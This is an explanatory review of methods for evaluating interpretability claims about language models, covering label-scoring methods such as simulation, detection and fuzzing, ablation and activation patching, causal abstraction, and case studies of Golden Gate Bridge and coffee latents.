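Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023) introduced simulation, the first widely used method for scoring labels with a language model, in *Language models can explain neurons in language models*. Paulo and colleagues added methods that need less compute, including detection and fuzzing.

| Method | What the scoring model reads | What it has to predict |
|---|---|---|
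| Simulation | The label and a passage | How active the latent is on each token |
| Detection | The label and several passages | Which passages the latent is active on |
| Fuzzing | The label and several passages with some tokens marked | Whether the marked tokens are ones the latent is active on |

The simulation score is the correlation between predicted and real activity. These scores are usually low. Feldhus and Kopf (2025) report in *Interpreting Language Models Through Concept Descriptions* that fewer than 1 per cent of GPT-4's labels for the 307,200 neurons of GPT-2 XL scored 0.8 or more.

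Different methods can give the same label very different scores. Paulo and colleagues describe a latent labelled as responding to web addresses that contain a query. The label scored 0.97 on fuzzing, where the scoring model only had to recognize that the marked text was part of a link. It scored 0.19 on simulation, where the model had to predict which part of the link activated the latent. A single high score may therefore mean only that the label is accurate enough to pass an easy test.

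Detection and fuzzing scores are often balanced accuracies, the average of the percentage of active passages that the scoring model accepts and the percentage of inactive passages that it rejects. Suppose a test has 20 active passages and 5 inactive ones. A model that accepts 16 of the 20 (80 per cent) and rejects 3 of the 5 (60 per cent) has a balanced accuracy of 70 per cent. A model that accepts every passage would score only 50 per cent.

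Balanced accuracy doesn't help if the inactive passages are too easy. Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023), in *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, imagine a neuron that is labelled "2000 and 2001" but is active only on "2000". A test can expose the mistake only if it includes a passage that contains "2001". If 1 per cent of passages in the corpus contain it, a test with five random passages will include one about 5 per cent of the time. In the other 95 per cent of tests, the label can get a perfect score although half of it is wrong.

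Huang and colleagues built harder tests for 300 neurons in GPT-2 XL whose labels had simulation scores of at least 0.8. For each neuron, they had a language model write sentences that fitted the label, and they searched a large corpus for other text that activated the neuron. On average, a neuron was active on 64 per cent of the sentences that fitted its label, and only 50 per cent of the examples that activated it fitted the label. A neuron labelled "days of the week" was active on a sentence about Wednesday and one about Philadelphia, but not on one about Thursday.

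This test was strict because it counted any activity above zero, while the labels described the neurons at their most active. Even so, labels with higher simulation scores did not tend to do better on it (the correlation across these 300 labels was −0.1).

A label's score also depends on which passages happen to be drawn for the test. In *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026) scored the same latents repeatedly while changing one part of the procedure at a time. For simulation scores on the small model Pythia-160M, the random choice of passages accounted for 59 per cent of the variance, and the design of the autoencoder for less than 7 per cent. The average score over all latents varied much less. But the ten best latents on one random draw overlapped with the ten best on another about as much as they would by chance, under both simulation and detection.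 With roughly 250 latents in the test, two random sets of ten would share fewer than one latent on average. A researcher who picks a latent because its label scored well should therefore score the label again on new passages before relying on it.

Rewording the label made little difference to simulation and detection scores, which suggests that both depend on the label's meaning. Fuzzing scores were unreliable even when only the wording changed.

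### High scores without the label

Feldhus and Kopf also caution that a high simulation score may reflect the scoring model's skill at spotting patterns more than the quality of the label. Chen (2026), in *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*, tested an extreme case by asking how high somebody could score without reading either the label or the passages.

Much of the evidence comes from Neuronpedia, a public website that stores latents with their labels and scores. A fuzzing test there for the small model GPT-2 typically has 20 active passages and 5 inactive ones. In each active passage, the program that builds the test marks every token on which the latent reaches at least 30 per cent of its maximum for that passage. In each inactive passage, it marks a number of tokens equal to the average number with any activity at all in the active passages, rounded up.

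Suppose the latent's activity on the tokens of an active passage is 0, 0, 1, 2, 10, 1, 0. Only one token reaches the threshold of 3, so this passage gets one mark. Four tokens have nonzero activity, so if the other active passages are similar, every inactive passage gets four marks. The scoring model is supposed to judge whether the marked words fit the label, but anyone who knows that inactive passages have four marks can get every answer right by counting.

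Chen applied this rule to 1,001 stored tests of 500 randomly chosen latents. It reached a balanced accuracy of 0.969, while the language models that had originally scored the labels reached 0.838. (Neuronpedia doesn't store the marks, so Chen rebuilt them by running the scoring software again.)

The comparison isn't quite fair, because Chen gave the rule the number of marks on the inactive passages, which the language models did not have. Chen then tried a rule that uses only the marks visible in the test and treats a passage as inactive if no other passage in the test has more marks. This rule scored 0.905. Chen found it after looking at the data, but in a preregistered test on 500 other latents it scored 0.902, against 0.844 for the language models. On 27 tests from a Gemma model, the result was too uncertain to show whether this rule did better.

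Token position also helps predict where the activity is. In these GPT-2 tests, the passages are 17 tokens long and the software centres them on the point of strongest activity, which is the ninth token in 91 per cent of active passages. Predicting activity on the ninth token and nowhere else gives an average simulation score of 0.732, which would look excellent for a label.

To find out whether the language models used these clues, Chen rebuilt the tests so that inactive passages had the same kinds of marks as active ones. The counting rule's score fell to 0.499, which is no better than guessing. Llama 3.1 70B, one of the models that had produced the stored scores, got 0.861 on the original tests, and its score changed by only 0.001 on the rebuilt ones, so it had apparently not been counting marks. The other main scoring model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, accepted active passages 24 percentage points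 less often when the middle token had no mark. It may have been using position, or those passages may have been harder to judge.

A score that a counting rule can beat isn't necessarily bad, but the score alone can't show that it is good. The risk of being misled is greater when researchers train a model to do the scoring. Chen trained a small model on Neuronpedia's passages, and a copy trained without any labels still reached 83 per cent of the first model's score.

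A more direct check is to give each latent a label that belongs to another one and score it again. If the score stays high, it didn't depend on the label. Chen did this with new passages of 64 tokens, cut so that the strongest activity could fall anywhere. The scoring model was Jev, a commercial model that chooses among fixed answers. Over 49 latents, the average correlation between its predictions and the real activity was 0.331 with the real labels and 0.013 with shuffled ones. Always predicting the middle token scored 0.003. With Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, as the scoring model, the correlations were 0.194 with the real labels and 0.019 with shuffled ones.

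These labels clearly carry information about the latents, but not much. A correlation of 0.331 corresponds to about 11 per cent of the variance in activity. Jev had scored higher, at 0.478, on Neuronpedia's passages. Chen varied the length and the centring of the passages separately and found that length accounted for the gap. Centring, which provides the position clue, made almost no difference.

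Researchers use these scores mostly to rank latents or compare autoencoders, and a clue that raised every score equally would not change the ranking. A preregistered test did not show that the clues had changed the ranking of the 49 latents. The one published difference between two autoencoders that Chen could check also stayed about the same when the mark clues were removed. Published rankings may therefore be right, but this evidence is weak, because the ranking test also failed to detect a position clue that Chen had deliberately added, which raised the scores but hardly changed the order.

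### A test for the rain label

Somebody who wants to know whether "rain" is the right label could proceed like this:

1. Collect passages from at least two sources that played no part in the labelling, and make sure that it rains in some of them.
2. Sample active passages from every tenth of the latent's range, including the weakest, along with inactive ones.
3. Add near misses. Some should be about rain but look different from the top letters, such as "it poured" or a mention of drizzle. Others should resemble the top letters in some other way, through floods, gloom, November or the spelling of "train".
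4. Score the real label, a number of shuffled labels, and the most plausible rivals, such as "gloom" and "falling water". Repeat this on several random draws.
5. Find the best rule that ignores the label, using such things as the length of the passages or the number and position of the marks. Report its score next to the label's.
6. Ask a second person, who doesn't know the hypothesis, to label the latent. Mix its passages with sets from random directions, and allow the answer "nothing in common".

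The test includes rival labels because a shuffled label is easy to beat. Labels from unrelated latents might include "legal contracts" or "French verbs", and "November" would do better than either on the farmer's letters. In tests by Paulo and colleagues, random labels typically scored 0.51 on both detection and fuzzing. Beating that score shows that a label has something to do with the latent, but another label may still fit better.

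Near misses can also improve a label. OpenAI reported higher scores when GPT-4 thought of possible counterexamples and revised its label after seeing how the neuron responded to them. The revised label then needs testing on new passages.

The second labeller matters because people differ widely in how readily they see themes. In the BERT study, one annotator recorded 23 patterns in 40 sets of sentences, and another recorded 40 patterns in 25 sets. If the second person writes "wet weather", the researcher should score that label on the same passages instead of deciding whether it sounds close enough to "rain". Van der Ben and colleagues found that labels with very similar wording could have substantially different scores.

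Suppose the analyst carries out the third step with 400 new passages and gets these results:

| What the passages mention | Passages | Latent active on |
|---|---|---|
| Rain | 100 | 62 |
| Burst pipes, dripping taps or falling tears, but no rain | 100 | 55 |
| Gloom, but no rain or other falling water | 100 | 4 |
| Dry November days on a farm | 100 | 3 |

The label "rain" is correct on 62 of the 124 passages where the latent is active (50 per cent) and 238 of the 276 where it is inactive (86 per cent), for a balanced accuracy of 68 per cent. The label "falling water" is correct on 117 of the active passages and 193 of the inactive ones, for a balanced accuracy of 82 per cent. If the analyst had left out the passages about pipes, taps and tears, "rain" would have scored 87 per cent, and nobody would have had a reason to try another label.

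These percentages depend on how many near misses of each kind the analyst included. With only ten passages about pipes and tears, the label "rain" would have kept most of its advantage over guessing. The analyst should publish the rows of the table along with the total, so readers can see that falling water without rain activates the latent almost as often as rain does.

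## Testing whether the network uses the concept

The label "falling water" may predict where a latent is active better than "rain" does, but neither label's score shows whether the network uses the latent. The latent could carry information that has no effect on the output. A researcher can test this by removing the latent, running the network again on the same input and comparing the two outputs.

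### Removing, adding and swapping

Ablation means removing part of a network's activity while it runs. To ablate a direction, a researcher subtracts the activation's component along it. "It rained all night" had the activation (3, 4) and a component of 5 along the rain direction (0.6, 0.8), so ablation leaves (0, 0). If the network then stops writing about rain, it depended on something the subtraction removed. But ablating one direction can also change the component along another that overlaps with it. The letter about a train had the activation (5, 0), which has a component of 3 along the rain direction. Ablating the rain direction changes this activation to (3.2, −2.4) and lowers its train component from 5 to 3.2, so the network may also write less about trains.

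Steering can show that a direction is able to influence the output, but not that it normally does, because the researcher chooses the strength.

Swapping, or activation patching, takes its values from a real input. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, illustrate it with landmarks:

1. Run the model on "The Eiffel Tower is in" and save the activation of one component.
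2. Run it on "The Colosseum is in", but put the saved activation in place of the component's own.
3. See whether the model answers "Paris" instead of "Rome".

If it does, the component probably carries something the model uses to locate landmarks. A researcher can also swap only the part of an activation that lies along one direction. The wedding letter's activation, (4, −3), has a part of size 0 along the rain direction. Replacing that with the rain letter's 5 produces (4, −3) + 5 × (0.6, 0.8) = (7, 1). Both original activations have length 5, while the new one has length 7.1, and perhaps no letter would produce it.

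Ablation can also overstate or understate what a component does. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment on zebra finches in which briefly silencing one brain region immediately disrupts a bird's song, yet birds with permanent damage to that region recover their song. The sudden silencing affects the song because it also disrupts circuits downstream. In language models, later components can partly compensate for a missing one, so a small change in the output may understate what the missing component did.

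### When either of two units is enough

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* illustrates the problem with a tiny network. Suppose its input is 1 if a letter mentions rain and 0 if it doesn't. Two units, A and B, each copy the input. If A or B is 1, the output is 1, which means the network mentions an umbrella.

Suppose units A and B both encode rain, and either one is enough to make the network produce umbrellas. Switching off only one of them changes nothing, because the other still encodes rain. An analyst who ablates one unit at a time will conclude that neither matters, although switching off both removes every umbrella from the output.

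Other analysts look for a circuit, a part of the network that reproduces its behaviour when everything else is switched off. One of them keeps unit A, switches off unit B and gets the right output for every letter. A colleague keeps B, switches off A and gets the same result. Their accounts are incompatible but equally simple, since each circuit has one unit. The analysts can use further interventions to decide between them.

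| Letter | Intervention | Network's output | "A alone" predicts | "B alone" predicts | "Either is enough" predicts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rain | None | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Rain | Set A to 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Rain | Set B to 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Dry | Set A to 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Dry | Set B to 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

An explanation is identifiable if the available evidence could single it out from the others under consideration. The circuit test alone can't do that here, so the analysts should report that A and B are each sufficient. With all five rows, only one explanation fits perfectly. More tests can only shrink the set of explanations that fit, but a researcher has to know which tests to add. Finding the right intervention can be the hardest part in a large network, because a backup may work in some contexts and not in others.

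The paper separates two sources of the problem. Underspecification means that several explanations fit the data equally well, as "rain" and "November" both fit the farmer's letters. It mainly affects methods that predict, such as probes and sparse autoencoders. Overdetermination means that the network contains several causes, such as A and B, each sufficient to produce the output. It mainly affects interventions. The paper mainly proposes allowing fewer kinds of explanation to address underspecification and intervening in more ways to address overdetermination. For the farmer's letters, though, adding a few written on rainy days in July would help more than any restriction on the probe.

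### The patching illusion

Makelov and colleagues showed that a swap can succeed through a route that the network doesn't normally use. Their toy network takes in a number and returns it unchanged. It has three hidden units:

- The first copies the input, but the output ignores it.
- The second is always 0, but the output would count it twice if it weren't.
- The third copies the input, and the output adds it once.

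An input of 1 gives the hidden activation (1, 0, 1), and an input of 5 gives (5, 0, 5). We then replace the first activation's component along the direction midway between the first two units, (0.71, 0.71, 0), with the second activation's component. The components are 0.71 and 3.54, and the difference of 2.83 adds 2 to each of those units. The activation becomes (3, 2, 1), and the output is 2 × 2 + 1 = 5. The network behaves as though its input had been 5, although the third unit, which normally determines the output alone, still holds 1.

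Makelov and colleagues found the same thing in the language model GPT-2 Small. It had to complete texts such as "Mary and John went to the store. John gave a book to", where the answer is "Mary". Earlier research had found that one block of neurons in layer 8 contributed little to this task. They searched that block for the direction that, when swapped, best made the model act as if the two names had changed places. A swap scored 0 per cent if it had no effect and 100 per cent if it made the two names equally likely on average.

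The direction they found scored 46.7 per cent. When they removed the part of it that can't affect the rest of the network, the score fell to 13.5. Swapping the whole block scored −8, meaning the model became slightly more confident of the right name. Many directions in the block can't affect the rest of the network, because it has 3,072 neurons but passes on only 768 numbers. The same search in the model's main stream of activations, which every later layer reads, found a direction that scored 140.7 per cent, and 127.5 without the part that can't affect the relevant later components. Makelov and colleagues therefore recommend swapping in the main stream and checking more than the final output.

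Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) rejected the word "illusion" in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*. They argued that even the toy network's third unit fails the test. Changing that unit from 1 to 5 gave an output of 5, but the same change gave only 1.8 after they removed the part of the unit's direction that doesn't affect the output.

That figure depends on the remaining direction being shorter than 1. If we stretch it back to length 1, the swap gives 5 again. But the misleading direction then passes the test too, because in this network both remainders point the same way, along (0, 2, 1). So the toy network doesn't show whether the test works.

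Wu and colleagues' other objections are stronger. The direction in GPT-2's layer 8 changed the model's answer in only 4.2 per cent of cases, and the score can reach about 50 per cent when the probability of the right name falls only from 0.505 to 0.5025. Makelov and colleagues had anticipated this objection. They argued that the model spreads the signal over several components, and that three components with an effect this large would change the answer. In another experiment, they searched for a direction using a single pair of facts and tested it on the same pair. Wu and colleagues pointed out that such a direction may only make the model give the one answer it was fitted to.

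Makelov and colleagues admit that the block in layer 8 could contain two real signals that normally cancel, though they think this is unlikely. Their best evidence comes from another experiment. They replaced the block's weights with random numbers and still found a direction, with an even stronger effect. The search would have succeeded even if training had put nothing about the names in the block, so its success is not evidence that the block learned to track them.

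### Thousands of explanations for one small network

In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) counted how many explanations pass the usual tests. They trained a network with two hidden layers of three units to compute XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. The network was small enough for them to try every circuit. Eighty-five circuits computed XOR perfectly on their own, and each could be consistently read as a set of logic gates in about 536 ways on average, giving 45,543 explanations in all.

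They also worked in the other direction, starting from an algorithm and looking for places in the network that behave like its intermediate steps. There are many ways to compute XOR, such as "either input, but not both" or "the first without the second, or the second without the first". They tried two candidate algorithms and found 159 perfect matches, including some for each algorithm.

Many of the 45,543 explanations may differ in ways few researchers would care about, such as one spare connection. Merging those would lower the count, but it wouldn't explain why two different algorithms both matched perfectly. Choosing the sparsest circuit also left more than one explanation.

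In a larger set of networks, the median number of circuit explanations rose from 38 with two units per hidden layer to 910,000 with five. Training one network on several logic gates at once reduced the number, at least up to four gates. Language models are much larger than these networks but also learn many more tasks, so it is hard to say which effect would be larger. Méloux and colleagues found 3,209 valid circuits in just the last few layers of a network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones.

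### Matching any algorithm to any network

Causal abstraction means matching an algorithm's steps to places in a network. The researcher fits a map from activations to the algorithm's intermediate values, swaps a value in both the network and the algorithm, and checks whether their outputs still agree. The interchange-intervention accuracy is the percentage of swaps after which the outputs agree. In the task with Mary and John, for example, the intermediate value could be whether the repeated name came first or second.

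Most researchers use a linear map, but the definition of causal abstraction doesn't require one. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that if the map can be non-linear, any network matches any algorithm perfectly under fairly weak assumptions. Roughly, these are that the network keeps its inputs distinguishable and that some activation leads to each output. A flexible enough map can then recognize the input, compute the algorithm's intermediate value itself, and write back an activation that the network simply turns into the required output.

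Language models with random weights also reached 100 per cent accuracy in practice on the task with Mary and John when the maps were flexible. So a perfect score from a flexible map is not evidence of what a network has learned. Restricting the map to linear ones avoids the trivial result, but it assumes that the network stores the values linearly, which may be false. Sutter and colleagues see no principled way to decide how much flexibility to allow. They did find that simpler maps were enough for a perfect match as training progressed. This suggests a better measure, which is to compare the simplest map that works in a trained network with the simplest that works in a random one.

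### Removing a model's hidden thoughts

Some newer language models do part of their reasoning without writing it down. They feed an activation, called a latent thought, back in as the next input. Earlier studies that read these thoughts reported that a model called Coconut, when solving puzzles, seemed to consider several routes through a graph at once and narrow them down. They also reported that a model called CODI seemed to store intermediate results when doing arithmetic.

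In *Observable Patterns Are Not Explanations*, Aswal, Ferraz and colleagues (2026) trained Coconut and CODI models from GPT-2 Small, along with a control that received fixed, learned inputs instead of its own activations. The control showed the route-finding pattern as clearly as Coconut did, and its activations matched intermediate results more often overall than CODI's. The researchers then removed the thoughts and measured accuracy.

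| Model | Routes, with thoughts | Routes, without | Arithmetic, with thoughts | Arithmetic, without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coconut | 98.0 | 97.8 | 35.7 | 7.7 |
| Coconut, training stages mixed | 96.0 | 91.8 | 30.8 | 39.1 |
| CODI | 80.0 | 80.0 | 41.8 | 25.6 |
| Control | 95.4 | 95.6 | 26.4 | 21.4 |

Coconut solves the route puzzles just as well without the thoughts in which researchers had seen it searching. In arithmetic, Coconut loses most of its accuracy when the thoughts are removed, but the version with mixed training stages becomes more accurate. That version was trained with varying numbers of thoughts, so ordinary Coconut may fail partly because prompts without thoughts are unfamiliar.

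Aswal and colleagues ran each model on a different problem but swapped in its thoughts from the original one. In the route puzzles, this restored none of the original output. In arithmetic, swapping in all the thoughts together restored more of the original output than any other swap they tried, in both versions of Coconut and in CODI. The thoughts in the mixed version therefore affect its answers, even though it gets more answers right without any thoughts.

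They also found the directions in each thought to which the model's error was most sensitive, and multiplied the thought's component along them by values from 0 to 100. In arithmetic, multiplying by 0 hurt every model, while doing the same to random directions had no effect. At high multiples, the random directions changed answers about as often as the chosen ones. In the route puzzles, multiplying by 0 was harmless, but at high multiples the chosen directions changed answers more often than random ones did, in both Coconut and the control.

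Aswal and colleagues conclude that the thoughts have some influence even where the model doesn't need them. But a dormant unit like the second one in the toy network would give the same result, since it has no effect at its usual value but a large one at an unusual value. The high multiples show that the thoughts could change the answer. Aswal and colleagues caution that such interventions can push a model outside its normal range.

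### Controls for an intervention

Suppose a researcher adds the falling-water latent's direction in increasing amounts while the network continues 200 text openings on everyday subjects. For comparison, the researcher adds the same amounts of twenty random directions and averages the results. The network also does some sums with the falling-water direction added.

| Amount added | Falling water mentioned, latent | Falling water mentioned, random directions | Sums right, latent |
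|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4% | 4% | 90% |
| 2 | 15% | 4% | 90% |
| 4 | 38% | 5% | 89% |
| 8 | 71% | 9% | 78% |
| 16 | 35% | 33% | 12% |

At 2 and 4, the latent has a clear effect that random directions lack, and the network can still do addition. At 16, the network has broken down, and any direction produces stray mentions of water. A researcher who tried only that amount, with no controls, would report a rise from 4 to 35 per cent. The steady increase at lower amounts, known as a dose-response curve, is much better evidence than any single row.

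The change along each random direction must be the same size as the change along the latent's direction. Multiplying components by the same factor, as Aswal and colleagues did, doesn't guarantee this. The activation (3, 4) has a component of 5 along the rain direction but only 3 along (1, 0), so multiplying each by ten adds 45 along the rain direction and 27 along (1, 0). Random directions can also be a weak comparison, since most of them barely overlap with anything the network uses. Directions from unrelated latents are a stricter comparison, and partly random directions can be stricter still. Korznikov and colleagues found that autoencoders with mostly random directions worked about as well for editing facts as fully trained ones.

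The openings used for testing should also be new. Makelov and colleagues tested their directions on names, objects and places not used in the search, and found that a search using only a few names overfit.

None of this helps to choose between "rain" and "falling water", because both labels predict the results in the table. The researcher needs an intervention for which the labels predict different results. If the network is continuing a story set in a kitchen, strengthening a rain latent should make it describe the weather outside, while strengthening a falling-water latent could just as well make it describe a dripping tap. Strengthening a November latent should add frost and ploughing, and perhaps no water at all.

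### One true algorithm or a useful model

Realists about explanation hold that a network runs a particular algorithm and that interpretability should find it. They can attribute the thousands of circuits for XOR, which seem to count against their view, to tests that were too weak. In the network with units A and B, two more kinds of intervention were enough to find the correct account. *The Dead Salmons* argues that realists need identifiability more than anyone, because evidence that fits several algorithms can't show which one the network runs.

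Pragmatists ask only that an explanation predict what the network will do and help people control it. Méloux and colleagues mention a precedent in physics, where Lagrangian and Hamiltonian mechanics assume different underlying entities but make identical predictions. If two explanations of a network were equivalent in that way, nobody would need to choose between them.

The accounts "A alone" and "B alone" aren't equivalent in that way. Both predict the umbrellas perfectly, but someone who believed the first and switched off A to remove the umbrellas would fail. If the concept were deception, that failure could be dangerous. Pragmatists therefore have to say which uses an explanation must serve and test it in those uses, which is close to what a careful realist would do anyway. The two disagree mostly about untested situations. A realist expects the true algorithm to hold there, while a pragmatist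 has no particular reason to expect that of a model that has only been useful so far.

Hu and colleagues try to specify which conclusion each kind of evidence allows. They propose that researchers treat their choice of unit, whether a neuron, a latent or a whole layer, as a hypothesis, and then test whether the network uses the information in it, what job it does, how the jobs of different parts depend on each other, and what stays the same after a change such as retraining. At every stage, researchers should consider how far the answer depends on the method of measurement. A single study may cover only some of these questions, and a later answer may lead researchers to revisit an earlier question.

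Their clearest example is an experiment on mice. Before a mouse makes a planned movement, activity on both sides of its motor cortex predicts the movement. When researchers briefly silenced one side, its activity soon recovered. When they silenced both, activity didn't recover before the movement was due. Either side could apparently maintain the plan and restore it in the other. The two sides are something like units A and B, and silencing only one would not have shown how much its recovery depended on the other.

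The proposal sets no thresholds, and Hu and colleagues haven't tested whether researchers who follow it make fewer mistakes, but it helps identify what is missing from a claim. Coconut's drop from 35.7 to 7.7 per cent in arithmetic, together with the swaps, is good evidence that the model uses its thoughts, but not of what the thoughts compute. The intermediate results that researchers can read in the thoughts don't establish that either, because the control has them too.

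## A worked judgement: the coffee feature

In May 2024 Templeton and colleagues trained sparse autoencoders on the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, then Anthropic's medium-sized model. They reported that the autoencoders produce interpretable features (their word for latents) and that these features can steer the model. Their most famous example was a latent for the Golden Gate Bridge. In January 2026 Ronge and colleagues published an attempt to reproduce both results on a public model, using a latent for coffee instead of the bridge.

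### The Golden Gate Bridge latent

Templeton and colleagues wanted to show that the bridge is reliably present in the text when the latent is active, and that changing the latent changes what the model writes. To test the first claim, they had another model, Claude 3 Opus, grade the text surrounding about 1,000 activations from 0 (the label is irrelevant) to 3 (the label cleanly identifies the text). When the latent was strongly active, the text was essentially always about the bridge. The latent was also weakly active on text about other bridges, monuments and tourist attractions. All the graded text came from the data they had used to train the autoencoder.

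The LessWrong post *Comments on Anthropic’s Scaling Monosemanticity* objected that naming a latent after its strongest examples gives "a false sense of security", because the bridge latent is usually active on text that has nothing to do with the bridge. Templeton and colleagues had argued that the strongest activations matter most because they affect the model most. Both points can be right, in which case the label needs a minimum activation strength above which it applies.

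They found it harder to measure whether the latent responds to every mention of the bridge. They did a basic check using the first sentence of Wikipedia's article on the bridge in languages such as Chinese, Russian and Greek, with any English in brackets removed. This latent had the highest average activity of any latent on every sentence. It also responded to pictures of the bridge, although they had trained the autoencoder only on text.

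To test the latent's influence, the researchers fixed it at ten times its highest observed activity, and the model began to describe itself as the Golden Gate Bridge. Anthropic briefly let the public talk to a model with the latent turned up, and *Golden Gate Claude* reports that this steered the model's answers towards the bridge. An effect at such a high setting doesn't show that the model relies on the latent in ordinary use.

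The same paper has better evidence for a less famous latent, which responds to errors in computer code. The researchers looked for cases that would show their label was wrong. The latent was active on the misspelled variable "rihgt" in three programming languages but not on the same misspelling in an English sentence, so it wasn't detecting typos in general. It was also active on division by zero, so it wasn't limited to misspellings. Turning it up made the model invent an error message for correct code, and turning it down made the model continue as if faulty code had worked.

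### Latent 9463 and coffee

Ronge and colleagues had no access to Claude's activations, so they used Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model. They paired it with Llama Scope, a public set of autoencoders with 32,768 latents for each of the model's 32 layers. They looked for a latent that, like the bridge latent, had a clear-cut meaning and a normal pattern of activity. They chose latent 9463 in layer 18, which a language model had labelled "mentions of coffee and related terms".

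In an English passage about a café, the latent was active on "coffee", "espresso" and nearby words, but not on "portafilter", "ristretto" or "crema". It was also active on coffee terms in German and Japanese translations of the passage. The German result is weak evidence that the latent represents a concept, because the translation keeps words such as "Arabica" and "Cappuccino", and "Kaffee" shares its last four letters with "coffee". The Japanese result is much stronger evidence, because the Japanese words share no letters with the English ones.

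They then wrote or chose four sentences for each of Anthropic's four grades of relevance. The latent's highest and average activity both rose with each grade. Anthropic had started with text that activated the latent and asked whether it was relevant. They started instead with relevant and irrelevant sentences and measured the latent's activity, which also gives some idea of how much relevant text fails to activate it.

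The grades are questionable. Every sentence in grade 2 ("loosely related") names a coffee drink: a latte, an espresso, a macchiato or a frappé. Three of the four sentences in grade 3 contain the letters "coffee". The rise between these grades could therefore come from the word "coffee" as easily as from the concept.

The paper contains two more reasons for caution. The latent is about as active on the marker that opens every text as it is on coffee words, so anyone using it to search for coffee has to ignore the marker. Judging by the highlighting in an appendix, the latent also appears to be active on the end of "covfefe" and on the letters "ffe" inside a string of nonsense.

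The researchers tested steering with the opening "My favorite drink is". Without steering, the model named a margarita. With a coefficient of 2, it wrote "coffee" and mentioned milk and sugar. A second opening described a part of a Swedish breakfast that grows mainly in Brazil. Without steering, the model continued with "100% Arabica coffee". With a coefficient of −2, it wrote "100% natural" and described a protein-rich health product.

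The appendix gives results for the drinks opening at more strengths. At strength 1, the model's output still named a margarita. At 2, 5 and 10 it was fluent text about coffee, and by 30 it included strings such as "grounds beans beans break break". Seeing the effect over a fivefold range of strengths is better evidence than the single example at 2, but there is only one opening, with one continuation at each strength.

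### Latent 30028 and coffins

Latent 30028 in layer 29 is labelled "references to coffee". Ronge and colleagues found that it responds to the token "coff", so it was active on both a text about a coffee shop and one about coffins. On the café passage, where "coffee" is a single token, it was not active on or around the coffee terms.

They also tested it with the opening "He told me that, at the funeral, five people lowered the", for which the two explanations imply different continuations. The unsteered model continued with "coffin", but at −20 it wrote "casket". If the latent stood for coffee, weakening it should not make the model less likely to write "coffin".

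A test that only turned the latent up would have missed this. At 10, 20 and 30, the model's favourite drink became coffee, as the label predicts. The only sign of a spelling effect came at 50, when the model began repeating "Coffe". In a sentence about drinks, a push towards words beginning with "coff" has the same result as a push towards coffee.

Two latents in layer 18 had similar problems. One, labelled "references to exposure to hazards or influential experiences", was also active on exposure in photography. At −10, the model replaced "exposure" in a sentence about camera settings with "way a picture looks". The other had a label about the word "Morocco" but was also active on "morning", "morals" and "morsels". At 10, the model changed a North African country from Algeria to Morocco, and at 15 it made a description of someone's day begin "in the morning". The last result is weak evidence,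 because many people would continue "My day starts" the same way.

In all these cases the labelling model gave a meaning to what looks like a word or a fragment of spelling. The latents may still be real units of the network that were mislabelled. Ronge and colleagues acknowledge that they can't tell whether such a failure comes from the latent, the label or the steering. But they also suggest that the spelling latents undermine the extraction of interpretable features more generally. That goes too far, because "words containing 'coff'" is an interpretable label and passes the tests that "references to coffee" fails.

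### Layer, strength and context

The researchers found more than 150 latents with "coffee" in their labels across the 32 layers, five of them in layer 18. They wrote ten terms to suit each of those five labels and compared the latents' activity on all fifty terms. The intended latent was the most active on two of the five lists, compared with an average of one by guessing. The labels were therefore little help in choosing between the latents.

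Some latents depended heavily on context. One labelled "references to drinks, particularly wine and coffee" was inactive on "coffee" alone but active on whatever followed "cup of" or "drank", including "poison". Another was active on "Africa" in "coffee from Africa" but not in "zebras from Africa". Latent 9463, by contrast, was active on "coffee" in any context.

Steering seemed to work best in the middle layers. Among the three latents labelled exactly "references to coffee", steering at a coefficient of 5 produced near-gibberish full of the word "coffee" in layer 6, fluent text about coffee in layer 19, and text that still mentioned the margarita in layer 29 (latent 30028). The researchers also noticed that the coffee latents were more active in deeper layers. If activations as a whole also grow with depth, adding the same amount makes less difference in deeper layers, so some of the apparent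 effect of depth may come from the scale of the activations.

The scale can also differ between latents in the same layer. *Compositional Literary Primitives in Instruction-Tuned LLMs* (2026) reports that in a sample of 40 latents from a larger Llama Scope dictionary, the lengths of the latents' directions range from 0.87 to 2.14. If the coefficient multiplies the unnormalised direction, a coefficient of 2 moves the activation by 1.74 for the shortest and 4.28 for the longest.

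Ronge and colleagues also describe their coefficient in two ways. In the main text, it multiplies the latent's existing activity, which would do nothing wherever the latent is inactive. In the appendix, it multiplies the latent's direction, which fits the results better. Neither matches Anthropic's coefficient, which is a multiple of the highest observed activity, so a 2 in one paper and a 10 in the other are not comparable.

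### The checks in order

The table shows the results of the checks for the bridge latent and the two coffee latents. "Passed" means the published evidence supports the label, even if the test was small.

| Check | Golden Gate Bridge | Latent 9463 | Latent 30028 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claim stated in advance, with results that would refute it | Not done: two conditions, no thresholds | Not done: no thresholds | Not done: no thresholds |
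| Noise inputs | Not done | Not done | Not done |
| Untrained network | Not done | Not done | Not done |
| Simpler baselines | Not done for this latent | Not done | Not done |
| Fresh text | Passed, in several languages | Passed on a few texts, with doubts about spelling | Failed: active on "coffin" |
| Intervention | Passed for influence, at an extreme strength | Passed for influence, on a few openings | Failed: removes "coffin" |

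The first row matters because the two papers address partly different claims. "Sparse autoencoders produce interpretable features" is true if a few latents are interpretable, so no number of bad coffee latents could refute it. Templeton and colleagues wrote that their first examples were meant only to show that such features exist. Ronge and colleagues tested whether the results generalize reliably enough for safety, and a few bad latents do count against that. Neither paper specifies what proportion of latents would have to pass.

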